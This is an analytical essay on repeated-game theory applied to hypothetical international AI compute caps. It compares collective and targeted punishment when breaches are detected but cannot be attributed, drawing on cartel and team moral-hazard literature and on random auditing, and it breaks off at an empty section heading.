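# Collective versus targeted punishment when breaches of AI limits cannot be attributed

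## Limits on AI, detection and attribution: the basic terms

An international limit on AI is an agreement among states to keep the development of artificial intelligence below some ceiling. The usual ceiling is on computing power, or compute, and restricts either how many specialised chips a party may own or how much calculation may go into training a model. Training is the automated process that sets a model's internal parameters. No such limit is in force. If one were, its members would monitor each other for breaches, and they might well discover a breach without learning who was responsible. They could then punish every member, punish only the member they believed responsible, or wait until an investigation identified the violator.

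### What a limit would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built by present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. It also forbids concentrations of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This compute cap covers both chips and their use, and it is severe. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than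 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft.

Drafters base AI limits on compute because chips are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that this makes it easier to place checkable controls on chips than on data or algorithms, the other two inputs to AI development.

A government could want a ceiling of this kind and still refuse to observe it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused and China did not, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that a state that takes precautions by itself may also weaken its own industry while still facing the hazards from everyone else's systems. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two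 countries that are both better off if both hold back, because the risk of catastrophe and development costs are lower, but that each have an incentive to advance in secret. Gan assumes these payoffs and works out what follows from them, without showing that governments see the matter this way.

In late 2026 the United States and China differed on AI regulation, and the two agreements they reached on AI did not cap compute. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. When their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary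 said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China, and others are expected to join. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, a US–China limit would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) stress in *How to Catch a GPU* that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may also fall over time, which would let more actors violate an agreement. As more countries join, the list of possible culprits grows.

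The members have no higher authority over them. In the MIRI draft, a council, at first just the United States and China, governs by unanimous consensus, so neither can overrule the other. Such an agreement survives only while its members find it worth keeping. Cartels face the same problem, since their members can hardly take a cheating partner to court. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) uses the term "self-policing" for a cartel in which each firm keeps to its quota because doing so is profitable, given how the others will respond.

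### Detection, attribution and three kinds of error

Detection means learning that a breach has taken place, and attribution means establishing which party committed it. Work on AI verification often does not separate the two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". Baker and colleagues define verification as detecting non-compliant parties, and treat penalising or stopping them as a separate step, enforcement. Both descriptions fit a check on one known state, where an inspector who finds a prohibited training run in the government's own data centre has both detected the breach and attributed it. But evidence about the members as a group can show that a breach took place without showing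 which member committed it.

In a hypothetical agreement, ten states are under a training cap, and each declares how much compute it used for training in each period. In one period, the declarations add up to 1,000 units. A joint monitoring body makes its own estimate from chip production, electricity use and similar evidence, and gets 1,080. It has apparently found 80 units of undeclared training, but it cannot tell from the total which state ran them, because the same 80 units in any other member state would have produced the same estimate.

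These estimates are noisy. If a state cheated and the estimate still came out near 1,000, the result is a missed breach. If nobody cheated and a mistake in the electricity figures produced the extra 80 units, the result is a false alarm. The members can make one error rarer, but the other more common, by changing how large an excess triggers an alarm. A threshold of 20 units will catch most breaches but often produce false alarms, while a threshold of 200 will produce few false alarms but miss most breaches.

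Misidentification means blaming a real breach on the wrong party. It can happen only when the members try to name the violator, because a total does not show who committed the breach. A compliant state that picked a culprit at random from the other nine would be wrong eight times in nine, and a more exact total would not improve those odds.

### The repeated game and its notation

The standard tool for studying agreements without an enforcer is the repeated game, a model in which the same parties make choices repeatedly and can reward or punish earlier conduct. In each period, every state either complies or breaches. A state gains immediately from a breach, but the prospect of losing the agreement's benefits in later periods deters it. In the simplest version, the grim trigger, every state complies until one breaches, and the others then punish that state permanently.

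Each state receives 1 per period when all states comply. A state that breaches while the others comply receives 1 + g in that period, so g is its gain from the breach. Punishment reduces a state's payoff to 0. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the current one. A state that expects to receive 1 in every period values that stream at 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ).

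Suppose first that every act is visible and that punishment, once it starts, never ends. A state that breaches gets 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. Compliance is the better choice when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which is the same as δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.5, any state whose δ is at least one third will comply. That condition is easy to meet, but it depends on every state seeing everything the others do.

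States under a training cap would instead have imperfect public monitoring, in which all parties see the same noisy signal of what was done but not the acts themselves. No signal then proves a deviation, although *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains that some signals can be more indicative of one than others. In the simplest case, the signal is either good or bad, and a bad signal appears with probability p₀ if all states comply and p₁ if one breaches. In the ten-state example, the signal is bad when the estimated total exceeds the declared total by more than an agreed margin. The false-alarm rate is p₀, and the chance of missing a lone breach is 1 − p₁. One state's cheating raises the probability of a bad signal by p₁ − p₀, and if this difference is zero, punishing states when the signal is bad does not deter cheating.

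| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of states in the agreement | 10 |
| δ | weight on the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| 1 | value of full compliance, per state and period | 1 |
| g | one-period gain from breaching while others comply | 0.5 |
| p₀ | probability of a bad signal if all comply | 0.05 |
| p₁ | probability of a bad signal if one state breaches | 0.5 |
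| 0 | payoff of a state under punishment | 0 |

The values are invented for the arithmetic. They describe a monitoring system that raises a false alarm in one period in twenty and misses half of all lone breaches.

A signal is anonymous if its probabilities are the same whichever party breached, as with the ten-state total. Under the opposite property, pairwise identifiability, breaches by two different parties shift the signal in statistically different ways. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) relies on a condition of this type to prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation on noisy public evidence. The condition can hold even when the evidence leaves the culprit uncertain. The ten-state total cannot distinguish the two states in any of the 45 possible pairs. Separate estimates for each state would do better, and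 so would random auditing, which means checking each party individually with some probability in each period. An audit finding identifies the state that breached, but auditing does not detect a breach by a state that was not checked.

For simplicity, the game repeats with the same g and δ in every period, but the technology would change over time. In Gan's example, chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the time a trailing country needs to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. A year spent looking for a culprit is therefore more dangerous late in an agreement than early in it.

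### Why the problem begins with three parties

When two states have an agreement and the signal indicates a breach, a state that complied knows that it did. If the breach is real and one of the two committed it, the complying state can conclude without an inspector that the other was responsible.

The inference is weaker than it sounds, partly because of false alarms. Suppose a compliant state gave its partner a 10% chance of breaching before the signal arrived. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.5, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 53% after a bad signal, which supports a strong suspicion but does not establish a breach. The state must also be sure that it complied itself, and that its companies and military laboratories did too.

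In a two-party agreement, an innocent party that knows its partner cheated cannot prove it to anyone else. Both parties can claim innocence, and an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell which is guilty. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017) analyses a similar problem in a different setting, a network in which each player observes only whether some neighbour has sent a signal. It shows that the players can agree on who broke the protocol only if every deviation has at least two witnesses. In a two-party agreement, the only witness to a breach is the other party, which is also a suspect. The lack of proof matters whenever a state needs allies, a court or the UN Security Council to join in the punishment.

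A non-party may also be to blame. An estimate based on world chip production includes chips held by states and companies outside the agreement, and the falling compute requirements that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would increase the number of non-parties that could be responsible. Two parties that had both complied could then each conclude that the other had cheated.

With a third party, the inference fails even if the breach is certain and no outsider could have done it. If C cheated, A knows that it was B or C, and B knows that it was A or C. Together, these facts identify C, but A and B can share them only by denying the breach themselves, and C will deny it too. Additional parties divide suspicion further. If a compliant member of the ten-state agreement starts from the same 10% chance that one of the others has breached, a bad signal again raises the figure to 53%, but this is divided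 among nine suspects, at under 6% each. The state has as much reason as before to think that somebody cheated, but very little reason to act against any particular member.

The honest members can sometimes devise a procedure that exposes the culprit. But Berwanger and Ramanujam prove that when the players cannot observe the overall state of the game, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a procedure exists.

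### Collective and targeted punishment

Collective punishment, such as suspending the agreement for all, falls on every party, while targeted punishment is aimed at the party held responsible. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) give price wars as an example of collective sanctions and fines as an example of targeted ones. They also illustrate targeted punishment with the federation of Quebec maple syrup producers, which monitors the sales of more than 7,000 members and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules. For collective punishment, they use David Hume's example of two neighbours who agree to drain a shared meadow, each knowing that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part.

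In the notation above, collective punishment takes all n states to 0, while targeted punishment takes one state to 0 and leaves the rest at 1. With ten states, the total loss per period is ten units under collective punishment and one under targeted punishment. The convention somewhat understates the loss from targeting, since sanctions usually also harm the states that impose them.

Collective punishment does not require identifying the violator. It also takes little resolve, because once the others have gone back to racing, a state does best by racing too. In Gan's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium alongside cooperation. Targeted punishment requires knowing who the violator is and having a way to punish that party while sparing the rest. In the industry that Green and Porter describe, firms sell an identical product at a common price and control only how much they produce, so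 they could not single out a cheat even if they suspected one. States have more options, including trade and chip supplies, and are more likely to lack the violator's identity than a means of punishment.

Punishment can also fall between collective and targeted. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) proposes that players who cannot tell which of several suspects deviated can try to punish all of them. If the signal is fully anonymous, every member is a suspect and the policy is collective punishment. If evidence narrowed ten suspects to two, the policy would punish only those two.

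Suppose the ten states can afford only one improvement to their monitoring. They could sharpen their estimate of the total until it caught nine lone breaches in ten instead of five, raising p₁ from 0.5 to 0.9, but they still wouldn't know which state to blame. Or they could leave p₁ at 0.5 and pay for state-by-state measurements, so that a bad signal would identify a state, though sometimes the wrong one. A breach must be detected before it can be attributed, but that doesn't settle which improvement would deter more cheating or do less harm to the states that comply. That depends on how often false alarms trigger punishment, how many states each punishment falls on, and how often the state identified is innocent.

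## Theory: the cost of punishing every party for one anonymous breach

Economists usually model collective punishment as a price war. In the industry that Green and Porter describe, firms have agreed to keep the price high by restricting their output. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but it cannot see the others' output. The price depends on total output and on random shifts in demand that no firm observes. When the price falls, a member may have secretly sold more than its share, or customers may have bought less.

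The firms agree in advance on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they keep to their quotas. When the price falls below it, they all drop the quotas for a fixed number of periods and produce what they would have produced without a cartel. Then they return to the quotas, regardless of what prices did in the meantime. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely, and the quotas hold if the expected loss from that risk is at least as large as the immediate gain.

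If the threat works, no firm cheats, but price wars break out anyway because demand is sometimes low. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so it can infer that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms still start a price war against partners they know to be innocent. Economists had tended to read repeated price collapses as failed attempts to form a cartel, but Green and Porter show that a working cartel can produce the same pattern.

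The firms go through with the price war because none of them gains by sitting it out alone, just as no state gains by holding back once the others are racing. If the firms made a habit of forgiving low prices, overproduction would carry no risk and the quotas would collapse. The argument is weaker against a joint decision to forgive, because all the firms would be better off if they agreed to ignore this one low price, and nothing in the model stops them from talking. Governments would be similarly tempted to forgive if an AI agreement had just lapsed over a suspected false alarm.

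In the ten-state example, the gap between declared and estimated compute corresponds to the price, the agreed margin to the trigger, and a mistake in the electricity figures to weak demand.

### The loss to each state

Suppose that after a bad signal, cooperation ends for everyone with probability φ, and all states then receive 0 permanently. The states could use a public lottery to decide whether cooperation ends. Suspending the agreement for k periods after every bad signal has the same effect on incentives as setting φ = 1 − δᵏ.

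Let V be the value of the agreement to one state, expressed as an average per period, so that permanent compliance without any punishment would be worth 1. If every state complies,

V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p₀φ)V.

The first term is this period's payoff of 1, which has weight 1 − δ in the average. The second is the value of future payoffs, which remains V unless a false alarm occurs and the lottery then ends the agreement.

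A state that breaches once and complies afterwards gets (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ(1 − p₁φ)V. Comparing the two expressions, compliance is at least as good when

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(p₁ − p₀)φV.

On the left is the immediate gain. On the right is the extra risk of a bad signal, multiplied by what the state loses if one appears. The states should choose the smallest φ that satisfies this condition, because they pay for any additional punishment themselves whenever there is a false alarm. At that φ the two sides are equal, so δφV = (1 − δ)g/(p₁ − p₀). Substituting this into the equation for V and dividing by 1 − δ gives

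V = 1 − g·p₀/(p₁ − p₀).

The discount factor has dropped out. It matters only for whether the scheme is possible at all, since φ cannot exceed 1. That requires

δ ≥ g/[g(1 − p₀) + p₁ − p₀].

If g = 0.5, p₀ = 0.05 and monitoring detects a lone breach with probability p₁ = 0.55, each state loses 5% of the agreement's value per period, and the discount factor δ must be at least about 0.51. If p₁ is only 0.15, each state loses 25% and δ must be at least about 0.87. In that case, ten states that never cheat would together lose 2.5 of the 10 units that full compliance is worth.

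More patient states do not lose less. With p₁ = 0.55, the figures are:

| δ | Chance φ of ending cooperation after a bad signal | Expected periods until cooperation ends | Loss per state and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 28.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 171 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 1,881 | 0.05 |

Patient states need only a much smaller chance of collapse, so their agreement lasts far longer. But they also care more about the distant periods after it collapses, and the two effects cancel exactly. To make a breach unprofitable, a bad signal must reduce each state's expected payoff by at least g/(p₁ − p₀), which here is one full period's payoff. False alarms impose that loss on innocent states in one period out of twenty, however much the states care about the future.

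The loss can also be written as g/(p₁/p₀ − 1), so it depends on how many times more likely a bad signal is after a breach than without one. If that ratio is no higher than 1 + g, collective punishment can't deter a breach at any level of patience. With the values above, this happens when p₁ is 0.075 or lower.

### Choosing when to punish

Other rules might cost the firms less than the trigger price. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the best scheme that treats all the firms in Green and Porter's model alike. They found that an optimal scheme can be very simple. The firms only ever produce one of two quantities, and two sets of prices determine which they produce next. In effect, the cartel punishes only after the prices that most strongly suggest cheating, and does so as severely as it can. A milder punishment would have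 to follow a wider range of prices, including some that are weak evidence of cheating.

The same reasoning applies to the estimate of total compute. Suppose the bad signal can be either a large excess or a small one. A large excess has probability 0.01 if all states comply and 0.31 if one breaches, while a small excess has probabilities 0.04 and 0.24. A breach therefore makes a large excess 31 times as likely, but a small one only 6 times as likely. If the states ignore small excesses, each loses about 0.017 per period instead of 0.05. They must be more patient, however, with δ at least 0.63 rather than 0.51, because a breach is more likely to go unpunished. Choosing the threshold well can avoid much of the loss, but some remains as long as a large excess sometimes occurs when every state complies.

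Checking the total more often is a less promising remedy. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, models two firms that sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. If news about the market arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond quickly, collusion is impossible, even if the firms may treat each other unequally or pay each other money.

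By a rough calculation, checking more often increases each state's loss, because each check gives weaker evidence and states can decide more often whether to cheat. Suppose the signal with p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.55 is annual, and the states replace it with a monthly one. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from month to month, a month of cheating shifts the estimate by a twelfth as much as a year of it, but the typical error shrinks only by a factof about 3.5, the square root of twelve. If the states set the monthly threshold to keep the yearly number of false alarms about the same, a bad signal is only four times as likely after a breach as without one, compared with eleven times for the annual signal. The loss per state rises from 0.05 to about 0.17.

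### When the signal names a state

Suppose the annual monitoring system also names a suspect, and the members punish only that state. In any period, a state that complies has a 0.005 chance of being named, compared with 0.505 for a state that breaches.

The system detects breaches no better than before. If all ten states comply, it names a state with probability 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. If one breaches, it names the violator with probability 0.505 and one of the nine others with probability 0.045, for a total of 0.55. When it names a state after a real breach, that state is the violator about 92% of the time.

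The earlier derivation still applies, with a state's own chance of being named replacing the chance of a bad signal. A breach still raises the risk of punishment by 0.5, so the deterrent is just as strong. But the loss per state falls to 0.5 × 0.005/0.5 = 0.005, and the ten states together lose 0.05 per period instead of 0.5. The minimum δ, the patience required of each state, falls only from 0.51 to 0.50. Attribution removes nine tenths of the harm to compliant states because a false alarm now leads to the punishment of one state instead of ten.

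This assumes that punishing one state does not harm the rest. If each punishment harmed every other member a fifth as much as the named state, the group's loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.14. If it harmed them all equally, the loss would be 0.5 again, and naming a suspect would not have reduced it. An AI agreement could come close to this second case. If the members expel the named state and it then trains without any limit, the others are exposed to whatever it builds. They may also decide that limiting their own training has become too risky. To reduce the group's loss, the members need a penalty that hurts the violator while keeping it under the cap, such as a fine or a smaller share of permitted compute.

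### Why fines cannot replace attribution

Collective punishment is wasteful because what the states lose goes to nobody. If the signal is anonymous and simply good or bad, the states can't avoid this waste by paying each other instead.

Let tᵢ be the amount that state i pays after a bad signal over and above what it pays after a good one, with a negative number meaning that it receives money. The state complies if (p₁ − p₀)tᵢ ≥ g. Since the signal is anonymous, p₁ − p₀ is the same for every state, and adding up the ten conditions gives

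(p₁ − p₀)(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₀) ≥ 10g.

If the states only pay each other, the payments sum to zero, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 5. Every state has to be worse off after a bad signal, which is impossible if the money stays among them. With p₁ − p₀ = 0.5, each must lose one unit, so ten units must leave the group after every bad signal. False alarms make this happen in one period out of twenty, at an average cost of 0.5 per period, the same as under collective punishment.

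Economists have long studied this problem in firms, where they call it moral hazard in teams. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes it as the problem of how to pay team members when they can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort. The team as a whole does best when each member works until the burden of a little more effort equals the value of the output it adds. A self-interested member will work that much only if it keeps the full value of what it adds. Ten members who divide the output among themselves can't all keep the full value of what they add. If they share equally, each keeps only a tenth of it and so works too little.

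*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) concluded that a team needs a principal, an outsider who runs a payment scheme that does not balance within the team. For the ten states, an outside body could pay each of them 0.05 in every period and collect 1 from each after a bad signal. If all comply, the body and the states break even on average, but the added risk of paying still cancels what a violator expects to gain from a breach. In theory, this removes the loss. In practice, the body would collect ten units after every bad signal, so it would profit from false alarms. It would also have to collect from ten governments that all deny a breach, with no authority above them to make them pay.

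A partial exception applies when the members dislike risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) studies a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the members except one when the outcome is bad and keeps the money in the team. If the members draw lots for who escapes, each faces a gamble in which it loses no money on average. Risk-averse members would rather avoid the gamble, so it works as a penalty. The contract can secure efficient effort in more cases than any other that balances the budget. False alarms would still harm honest states, however, because the gamble must be as unpleasant as the fine it replaces to deter a breach, and honest states would face it after every accidental bad signal.

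Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) proved in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* that repetition doesn't solve the problem either. Two partners each choose how much effort to put into a venture and share the proceeds equally. The venture's probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to 1. Neither sees the other's effort, and effort costs each partner q times its square. With q = 2.8, partners who think only about the current period each get about 0.27, while efficient efforts would give each of them about 0.36. However patient the partners are, if they discount the future at all, no equilibrium gives them more than 0.30 on average, so repetition closes only a little over a third of the gap. The loss disappears only if they do not discount the future.

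In the best equilibrium of this example, the partners work harder than is efficient, so hard that the venture cannot fail unless one of them slacks. This wastes effort but prevents false alarms. States under a compute cap could similarly stay so far below the ceiling that no measurement error would look like a breach. They would then give up permitted uses of AI, whereas Green and Porter's firms put up with price wars.

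Radner and colleagues also explain that the partnership must reward an unobserved partner after good outcomes and punish that partner after bad ones, and that the two must average out to the payoff it is trying to sustain. If it can observe neither partner, it must reward both at the same time, so the average has to be lower than the best they could achieve. If only one party were unobserved, the other could provide the reward and receive the penalty, and no value would be lost. An employer and an employee can do this, and so could the members of an AI agreement in which only one member's compliance was in doubt.

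### Partial clues and pairwise identifiability

The proof that fines fail depends on every state's breach having the same effect on the signal, so it does not hold if those effects differ even slightly between states.

In an example with two states, A and B, monitoring sometimes produces a clue pointing to one of them, such as the region where electricity use rose. If both comply, each clue appears by accident with probability 0.025. If A breaches, the clue against A appears with probability 0.33 and the clue against B with probability 0.22. If B breaches, these probabilities are swapped. As before, the total chance of a clue is 0.05 without a breach and 0.55 with one. A clue that follows a breach points to the right state only 60% of the time.

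Destructive punishment of whichever state the clue points to would reduce losses only slightly. By the earlier formula, each state would lose about 0.041 per period instead of 0.05. Suppose instead that the suspected state pays the other a sum T. If A breaches, its chance of having to pay rises by 0.305 and its chance of being paid rises by 0.195, so the breach costs it 0.11T on average. A payment of about 4.5 therefore deters a gain of 0.5. When both states comply, each pays as often as it is paid, so false alarms cause no average loss, even though the clue is too weak to convict anyone in court. This assumes that the states don't mind the risk and that payments arrive in full.

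The general form of this condition is pairwise identifiability, which the 1994 theorem by Fudenberg and colleagues relies on. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey, calls its version pairwise full rank. If each state can only comply or breach, there are three lists of signal probabilities, one for when everyone complies, one for when A breaches and one for when B breaches. The condition holds if none of these lists is a weighted sum of the other two. An anonymous signal fails because the second and third lists are identical. A signal with only two values always fails, because among any three lists of two numbers, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The regional clues have three outcomes (no clue, a clue against A, a clue against B), and they satisfy the condition.

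Roughly, the theorem states that if every efficient combination of actions passes this test for every pair of parties, sufficiently patient parties can get as close as they like to full efficiency. The condition makes this possible by allowing transfers between parties. An *Erratum* to the 1994 paper, which repairs the proof of one step, confirms that pairwise identifiability lets the parties enforce an agreement while moving payoffs from one to another at a fixed rate. These transfers don't require money. A state under suspicion could accept a lower compute allowance for some years while the others received more, as long as the total stayed under the cap.

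A body that assesses each member separately can supply signals of this kind. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, applied the theorem to companies that have agreed to tell each other about security breaches, though each would rather listen than disclose. They showed that patient companies can cooperate even if a monitor's assessments of them are imperfect. They also found that companies without a monitor can cooperate if they have a platform for reporting their own beliefs about who is keeping to the agreement.

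The theorem can sometimes apply even when a signal looks anonymous. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, trace the cartel's inefficiency to the assumption that all firms behave alike, and say that the inefficiency disappears for very patient firms once they may behave differently. Radner and colleagues' partnership is inefficient for a different reason. It has only two possible outcomes, which are too few to tell the partners' many possible actions apart.

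When states behave differently, a signal can help identify which one cheated, even if it contains no information about location or ownership. Suppose the signal can be green, amber or red, and red appears only when two states breach at once. State A has permission to breach in secret in one period out of ten, chosen at random. Red will sometimes appear if state B cheats, because B's breach can coincide with A's. It cannot appear if A overuses its permission while B complies, so red incriminates B.

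This trick requires very large payments. Suppose amber has probability 0.1 with no breach, 0.6 with one and 0.1 with two, red has probability 0.5 with two, and each breach brings a gain of 0.5. A then pays B one unit after amber, and B must pay A at least 18 after red. Limiting A's permission to breach to one period in a hundred wastes less, but raises that minimum to 198. It is hard to imagine governments signing an AI treaty that licenses secret breaches, so in practice a signal of this kind remains anonymous.

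Large payments also require patience. A state can refuse to pay, but the others can see which state refused and exclude it. It will pay only if the future of the agreement is worth more to it than the money. At δ = 0.9, that future is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 9 periods' payoffs, enough to make the payment of 4.5 credible. If the regional clues were right only 51% of the time, the necessary payment would be about 45. States with δ = 0.9 would refuse it, while states with δ = 0.99, for whom the future is worth 99, would still pay. As Wolitzky points out, the theorem works even with signals that are almost uninformative, but the weaker the signal, the closer δ must be to 1. The theorem also holds the number of parties fixed while patience increases, which Sugaya and Wolitzky consider unrealistic for large groups.

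## Theory: how the number of states changes the comparison

An AI limit might begin with two member states and end with fifty. This growth would hardly matter if every state could see what every other state did, because the patience needed for cooperation under such perfect monitoring does not depend on the size of the group, as Wolitzky notes. When signals are noisy, the number of states can matter a great deal, and far more for collective punishment than for targeted punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed this by letting the number of players, their patience and the quality of monitoring vary together.

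### One bit, with and without noise

In their opening example, N players each decide in every period whether to cooperate. A player's payoff is the fraction of players who cooperate, minus a fixed cost if she cooperates herself. Everyone then sees a single bit, which is 0 if all cooperated and 1 if anyone did not. This signal is anonymous, but it can sustain cooperation. If the cost is 0.5 and everyone stops cooperating for good once the bit is 1, a discount factor δ of 0.5 is enough for any N, because each player knows that her own defection is certain to end cooperation.

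Noise removes that certainty. Suppose each player's act comes out as the opposite of what she intended with probability π, independently of the others, and the bit depends on what the players actually do. For example, a government under a compute cap might mean to comply but fail to control one of its companies. With π = 0.1 and ten players who all intend to cooperate, the bit is 0 in only 35% of periods. One player's defection can change the bit only if the other nine acts all come out as intended, which has a probability of 39%. With 100 players, that probability is about 3 in 100,000, so the bit is 1 in practically every period and a player loses almost nothing by defecting.

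The players could choose a better bit, such as whether the number of good outcomes reached its expected level. Wolitzky explains that one player's chance of changing such a bit falls only in proportion to 1/√N. With 10% noise, the chance is about 13% for 100 players and 1.3% for 10,000. It still approaches zero as N grows, so at any fixed δ a large enough group cannot cooperate using one bit per period. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the number of bits required grows in proportion to the number of players.

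### How much a signal can carry

Channel capacity, C, is a measure from information theory of how much information a signal can carry. Let X be the list of players' individual outcomes and Y the public signal. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X, and C is the highest mutual information that any behavior by the players can produce. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many players it covers. A signal that reports the outcome of each of N players separately can carry N times as much.

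Their first theorem limits how much self-restraint any equilibrium can sustain. Let R be the range of a player's payoffs in one period, and let every individual outcome have a probability of at least π whatever the player does. Then the average gain that players forgo by not simply doing what pays best in the current period is at most

√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N) × √2(1 − 2π)/π × R.

If (1 − δ)N/C is very large, this bound is close to zero and cooperation is impossible.

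The proof combines three facts. First, a player can influence the signal only through her own outcome, so if the signal carries little information about that outcome, she has little influence on the signal. Second, when the noise is independent across players, the information the signal carries about each player sums to at most C, so the average is at most C/N. Third, patience strengthens incentives more slowly than one might expect. A group that reviews each player's record over a longer period can threaten a larger penalty, but a single act is then less likely to change the result of the review.

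The result holds even if only a mediator sees the signal and privately tells each player what to do. A monitoring body therefore could not get around the limit by keeping its data secret or sharing it more cleverly. It would need more information about individual members. An estimate of total compute does not provide this as membership grows, because the amount of information it can carry stays roughly fixed, as with a market price or the pollution level in a shared river. Seller ratings on eBay carry more information as the number of sellers grows, because each new seller brings a new rating.

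The bound is very loose for small groups. Suppose that noise is 10%, the signal is one bit, and the gain from a breach is half the payoff range. At δ = 0.9, the bound then rules out full compliance only for groups of more than about 3,200 members. For ten states, it rules out full compliance only if δ is below about 0.03.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) reached a related result in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. They used differential privacy, a standard from computer science for protecting people whose data appear in published statistics. It limits how much any one participant can change the probability of any published result. Pai and colleagues show that if signals meet a strict enough version of this standard, players with a given δ do little more in any period than pursue their immediate interests.

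They use differential privacy only as a mathematical condition, but it creates a problem for arms control. Governments will want a monitoring body to publish figures that conceal what each of them is doing, and the better the figures conceal this, the less they deter breaches. In its simplest form, differential privacy caps the factor by which one state's breach can raise the probability of a bad signal. Collective punishment requires that factor to exceed 1 + g, so a cap of 1.5 or lower would rule it out when g = 0.5.

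### Random auditing

A monitoring body that cannot watch everyone can still learn about individuals through random audits. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's version, each player's outcome is made public each period with probability η, independently of the others. The capacity C of this signal is at most a constant times ηN. Their second theorem implies that such audits can support practically any outcome that leaves every player clearly better off than without cooperation, if (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is close to zero. Their first theorem shows that cooperation fails if (1 − δ)N/C is large. The two conditions differ only by the factor log N, so no other form of monitoring with the same capacity could do much better.

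The ten-state example shows what auditing costs the members. Let g = 0.5, let an audit of a compliant state go badly 10% of the time and an audit of a violator 90% of the time, and let the members punish only the state that fails. By the formula for the loss from punishment, each state loses 0.0625 per period. That figure does not depend on how often the audits take place, because rarer audits reduce wrongful and deserved punishments in the same proportion. Only the required patience changes:

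| Chance that a given state is audited | Minimum δ | Loss per state and period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.0625 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.0625 |

A body that could inspect only one state in ten would therefore deter breaches as well as one that inspected them all, as long as the states were patient enough and could not predict which of them would be inspected next. But it would find only a tenth of the breaches that did occur. If one undetected training run could do irreversible harm, monitoring also needs to find the breaches that were not deterred, which random auditing does badly.

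The scheme in the proof is gentler than punishing a state after one failed audit. Each state has a running account over a block of many periods. Its audits raise or lower the balance, which determines how well the state is treated in the next block. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a block. Occasionally an account drifts beyond its limit, and ordinary cooperation then stops for every state until the block ends. This is very unlikely for any one account, but the chance that it happens to at least one rises with the number of accounts, which is why the factor log N appears. This targeted scheme therefore sometimes leads to collective punishment, but no state can cause it by pushing another state's account over the limit.

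In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players also wait for evidence to accumulate before punishing. They see each other's actions but not the probabilities used to choose them, and they punish when a statistical test rejects the agreed pattern. If they are patient enough, they can again sustain almost any outcome that is acceptable to all of them.

The auditing theorem requires a separate, independent signal about each player. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture, but have not proved, that a weaker condition, pairwise identifiability, would also be enough if the players were even more patient.

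### The tail test

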